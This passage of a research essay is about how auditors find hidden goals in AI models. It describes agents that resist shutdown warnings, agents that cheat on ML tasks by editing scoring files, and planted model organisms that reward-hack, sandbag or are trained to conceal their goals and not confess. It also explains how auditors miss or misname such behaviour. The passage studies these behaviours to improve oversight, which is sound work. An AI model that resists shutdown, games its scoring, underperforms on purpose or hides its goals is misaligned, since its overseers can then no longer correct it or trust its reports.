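An auditor can look for candidate categories in a model's internals. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcuts that image classifiers rely on, without specifying them in advance. For each image a classifier got wrong, they computed a change to the classifier's activations that would push it towards the right answer, then looked for patterns that these changes tended to add or remove. In a classifier of land birds and water birds, the patterns corresponded well to the background of the photograph, the known shortcut. In a classifier that judged whether celebrities were blond, the expected shortcut was gender, but the patterns matched gender only weakly. Suppressing them still raised accuracy on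 the worst-served group by up to 10.4 percentage points. Vitry and colleagues suspect that their method has trouble capturing something as abstract as gender. Another possibility is that the classifier used an unnamed category that overlaps with gender, in which case an auditor who separated only gender from hair colour would leave part of the shortcut in place.

### Same decision, different story

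The auditor next changes the surface details of the situation while keeping the agent's options, their consequences and the order of priority among its instructions the same. The shutdown warning might become a notice that the building loses power at six, or that a colleague needs the machine. If the agent stops resisting once the word "shutdown" is gone, it was responding to the word, or to a familiar kind of story about AI, and neither of her vocabularies fits.

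The researchers who tested the useless key also rotated and reflected their grids. They found no significant difference, which is reasonable evidence that the agent responds to the task and not to a preferred direction.

A result of "no significant difference" can also come from having too few runs. With 50 runs of each story, a standard test would miss a fall in resistance from 96% to 86% more often than not. The auditor should therefore report how large a change she could have missed.

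An auditor can easily change the decision by mistake when rewording the story. If an agent resists having the machine decommissioned but not handing it to a colleague who needs it, the agent might have noticed a real difference in the consequences, because the colleague may give the machine back, whereas a decommissioned machine never restarts. The test also misses the effect of anything all the stories share. If they all read like an examination, the agent may behave well in every version because of that.

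### Scoring the predictions

The auditor can now check how well each vocabulary predicts behaviour in new conditions. She needs to include two competitors that she does not believe. One is a null model, which predicts resistance half the time regardless of the situation. The other is a grue-like rival, built to make the same predictions as her favourite vocabulary in every case so far and different predictions in the new ones.

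Suppose all the warnings so far came during programming work, and the auditor now moves the agent to office work. According to her grue-like rival description, the agent resists interruptions to programming, but in any other work resists only after the task is done. In 100 new warnings, the agent resists 45 of the 50 that interrupt a task and 5 of the 50 that follow finished work. Each description must assign a probability to every action, and its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what the agent actually did, so lower is better.

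| Description | Probability of resisting | Cost in programming work (bits) | Cost in office work (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 50% always | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 96% always | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Finishing the task | 96% if unfinished, 4% if finished | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Grue-like rival | The same in programming, reversed elsewhere | 0.24 | 4.19 |

"Self-preservation" does worse than the null model because its predictions are confident and wrong half the time. The auditor could soften them to 50%, but they would then be the same as the null model's. "Finishing the task" predicts office work less well than programming, so something about the new setting matters a little. The auditor includes the grue-like rival to check whether the new conditions differ from the old ones in the way she intended. If it had scored as well as her favourite in the second set of warnings, they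 would not have differed in that way.

There is always a grue-like rival vocabulary that matches the auditor's preferred one in every case she has tested but differs in others, such as medical work or next March. A good score therefore supports her vocabulary only in conditions like those she tested, unless she has some independent reason to think that the differences between those conditions and others do not matter to the agent.

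In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this kind of scoring. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden rules, such as answering "yes" if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An AI auditor saw ten cases with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to 90 more. One baseline copied the answer from the most similar of the ten cases, and another took a vote among randomly generated rules that fitted all ten. An auditor who cannot beat these baselines has no evidence that her description adds anything.

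Some of the models could explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation and some had no training in explaining. With truthful models, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool that examined the model's internals. With the rest, tools that measured how sensitive the answer was to each input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. But the inputs were ten named fields, such as "logging" and "risk estimation", and every rule used those fields. The benchmark therefore tests whether an auditor can find which words matter when the right words are already supplied, which is an easier problem than the one in the corridor.

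### Which description does the model extend?

An auditor who can train copies of a model can also train one on new cases where two descriptions agree, then test which description it extends to cases where they differ. For instance, she could give the copy short reports and teach it to answer "yes" when a machine switches off halfway through a job and "no" when it keeps running and finishes the job. Both "the machine stopped" and "the job was left unfinished" fit those answers. She then gives the copy a report of a machine that switches off after finishing its job, and another of a job that somebody cancels while the machine keeps running. The copy's answers show which predicate the model projects, in Goodman's sense, from evidence that fits both.

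Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a measurement called an inductive bias probe. The researcher proposes a set of underlying states, such as the possible positions on a game board, and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In the simplest version, she gives every state a random label of 0 or 1, trains the model on a few labelled inputs, records its predictions for the others and repeats this with many random labellings. If the model makes different predictions for inputs in the same state, the states are too coarse for this model, because they group inputs that it separates. If it makes the same predictions across the labellings for inputs in different states, the proposed states are too fine.

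Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Those predictions might have suggested that it had learned Newton's laws. For the proposed states, the researchers used the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit's future under those laws. They then created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state and trained the network on each. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

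The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that summarised its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that had access to the true state, so the search was working.

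The result rules out Newton's states as the categories this network readily extends, but it does not show that networks trained on orbits have no compact description of them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) trained similar networks on simulated planets and found that those given a long history of positions fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did. Networks given only the last two positions computed gravitational forces internally. A list of vocabularies containing only Newton's would have been too narrow for these networks. Auditors risk the same mistake if they test one human theory and treat its failure as an absence of structure.

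Vafa and colleagues did look for an alternative in the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always chose legal moves, but did not generalise well according to the full position of the discs. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Further measurements confirmed that the networks tended to group positions by which moves came next. This grouping follows from what they had learned to do, and "the board" was too fine a description of it. (The probe cannot choose between "black" and "mine" as names for a disc, because it tests how a vocabulary groups whole positions and takes no notice of what anyone calls them.)

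A major advantage of this method for an auditor is that the model does the generalising. However, she needs permission to train copies, and training may change the categories she wants to measure. A model that readily extends "the job was left unfinished" to new cases has that category available, but the category may not affect how it acts, so the auditor still has to check the result against the original agent's behaviour.

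### When a vocabulary marks its own work

Choosing the vocabulary that best predicts the next entry in the log can select the wrong one, however much data there is. Kandemir and Çelikok prove this for an agent that chooses between two ways of grouping states by how well each predicts its own labels.

The example has four states. From the start state, the agent moves to room A or room B with equal probability. In room A, one action has a small chance of reaching the reward state, where the agent then stays. In room B, only the other action can reach it, also with a small chance. Any move that doesn't reach the reward sends the agent to A or B at random. The true abstraction distinguishes the two rooms, while the coarse one labels both "room".

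Someone using the coarse labels can predict "room" nearly every time and nearly always be right. Someone using the true labels has to guess whether A or B comes next, a coin toss that adds a bit of uncertainty to each move. The coarse abstraction therefore scores better, although it omits the one distinction the agent needs. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that its lead grows by at least 0.44 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per episode after an initial allowance for chance. This allowance is large enough that, for 10,000 episodes of four steps each and 95% confidence, the guarantee takes effect only after about 8,300 episodes.

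The lead does not depend on how the agent explores. If the agent acts through the coarse labels, its log in those labels is exactly what a world with a single room would produce, so an auditor cannot detect the mistake by testing that log. Predicting rewards as well does not help in this example. The auditor can detect the mistake only by examining the original states.

The theorem shows that such cases exist for every episode length of four steps or more. It does not imply that coarse vocabularies usually score better, or that every score has this flaw. Kandemir and Çelikok show that a score based on how much the current label and action reveal about the next label is never higher for a coarser version of the true abstraction than for the true abstraction itself. Scoring both abstractions on a shared target, such as the original states or the value of each action, also avoids the problem.

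The result is about agents that choose their own abstractions, so it applies to auditors only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A log in which nearly every step is labeled "working on task" is very easy to predict, but the label may merge honest work with sabotage. An auditor comparing vocabularies should test how well each one predicts the same thing, such as the raw commands, and should keep the raw record so that somebody can check what the labels merged.

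### Audits with a known answer

All these tests can be tried on model organisms, where the experimenters know what they planted. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. This is encouraging, because the teams had to describe the objective themselves. But the result covers only one objective in one model, and the same people can't repeat an exercise like this.

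Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI auditor so that they could repeat the exercise. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or growing more excitable as a conversation goes on, and trained them not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue.

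Several failures came from the auditors' vocabulary. Some auditors could read summaries of earlier conversations from Petri, whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. The summaries for the excitable model described its escalating enthusiasm directly, but the auditors classified it as sycophancy, a familiar category, and missed the behaviour. Auditors with the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as those without. Half of them used those questions to ask about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors without the summaries almost never raised. Having a ready-made list of concerns helped them catch a listed behaviour, deferring to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but made them worse at catching an unlisted one, secretly protecting animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

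How easily tools find a behaviour also depends on how experimenters planted it. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirks by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models in each group showed their quirk about equally often, but the tools still found some versions much more easily than others. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often among the hardest to find, and those learned from another model's outputs were generally harder still.

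Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, asked what might explain such differences. They planted one of three biases in medical models, for example recommending low doses to Asian patients, and had an AI auditor examine 163 models that showed their bias reliably. The auditor identified racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. It did much better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). Among models with the racial bias, one of the internal tools revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had remained better at ordinary conversation. These are correlations, and the last two run in opposite directions, so they don't support a simple rule that realistic organisms are harder, or easier, to audit.

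An auditor's success rate on model organisms is therefore partly a fact about how somebody trained them.

### Goals planted in English

These successes also call for caution because everyone involved shares a vocabulary. An experimenter usually writes the planted goal as an English sentence, a language model turns that sentence into training data, and a judge compares the auditor's guess with the same sentence. The trained model may well have acquired the goal in that vocabulary too. An agent that learned a goal from rewards alone might group situations in a way that no short sentence captures.

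Some evidence suggests that this does favour the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour either by training on documents that described it or by training on conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on descriptions were easier to audit. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded on 51.3% of attempts in the easiest group, which was trained on descriptions, and 22.2% in the hardest, which was trained on demonstrations. Differences in the two groups' training against confessing account for some of the gap, but the advantage of descriptions does not depend on that comparison alone. Models trained on descriptions also admitted to the behaviour more readily, so the auditor may have benefited from confessions as much as from a shared vocabulary. The same doubt applies to the success of natural language autoencoders on a planted motive.

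A fairer test would plant goals that no familiar English word describes. For example, one model organism might resist interruptions only when its task is unfinished and an even number of files is open. It would learn this rule through reward, without any document that states it. Pando's randomly generated rules come closest to this, although they were built from parts that had names. The test would show whether auditors describe such a goal correctly or confidently report "self-preservation" instead.

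### Models with nothing planted

If every model in a benchmark has a hidden goal, an auditor who always reports one looks more reliable than she is. AuditBench gives credit for one correct guess among ten and doesn't penalize the other nine. Given an ordinary model and the same instructions, an auditor would submit ten goals that nobody planted. Some might be true, because the original model had quirks of its own, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring harder to interpret.

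Few studies have measured false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of auditors a mixture of harmless models and models that deliberately underperformed. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three harmless models. This result does not estimate the usual rate of false alarms, because there were only three harmless models and the opposing team had given them odd but innocent habits to mislead the auditors. But it shows how readily investigators who expect a hidden motive can find one in behaviour that is merely strange. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier blind auditing games had not included harmless models built to mislead auditors.

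Auditors do much better when the question is about actions. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used AI auditors from three companies to check whether agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The auditors all flagged the five runs known to involve cheating, and they flagged none of 40 runs from the main experiment. Human reviewers agreed with all 15 of the clean verdicts they checked. The auditors had explicit criteria for cheating, and the cheating was conspicuous. A reader can find an edit to the scoring file in a transcript, but has to infer that the agent wanted a high score.

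An audit's false-alarm rate can matter more than its detection rate. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden goal, and an audit catches three-quarters of those but reports a goal in a fifth of the ordinary models. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag 190, so only one report in six would be true. An auditor can estimate her false-alarm rate by including ordinary models among those she examines, without knowing which they are, and counting how often her vocabulary leads her to report a goal in them.
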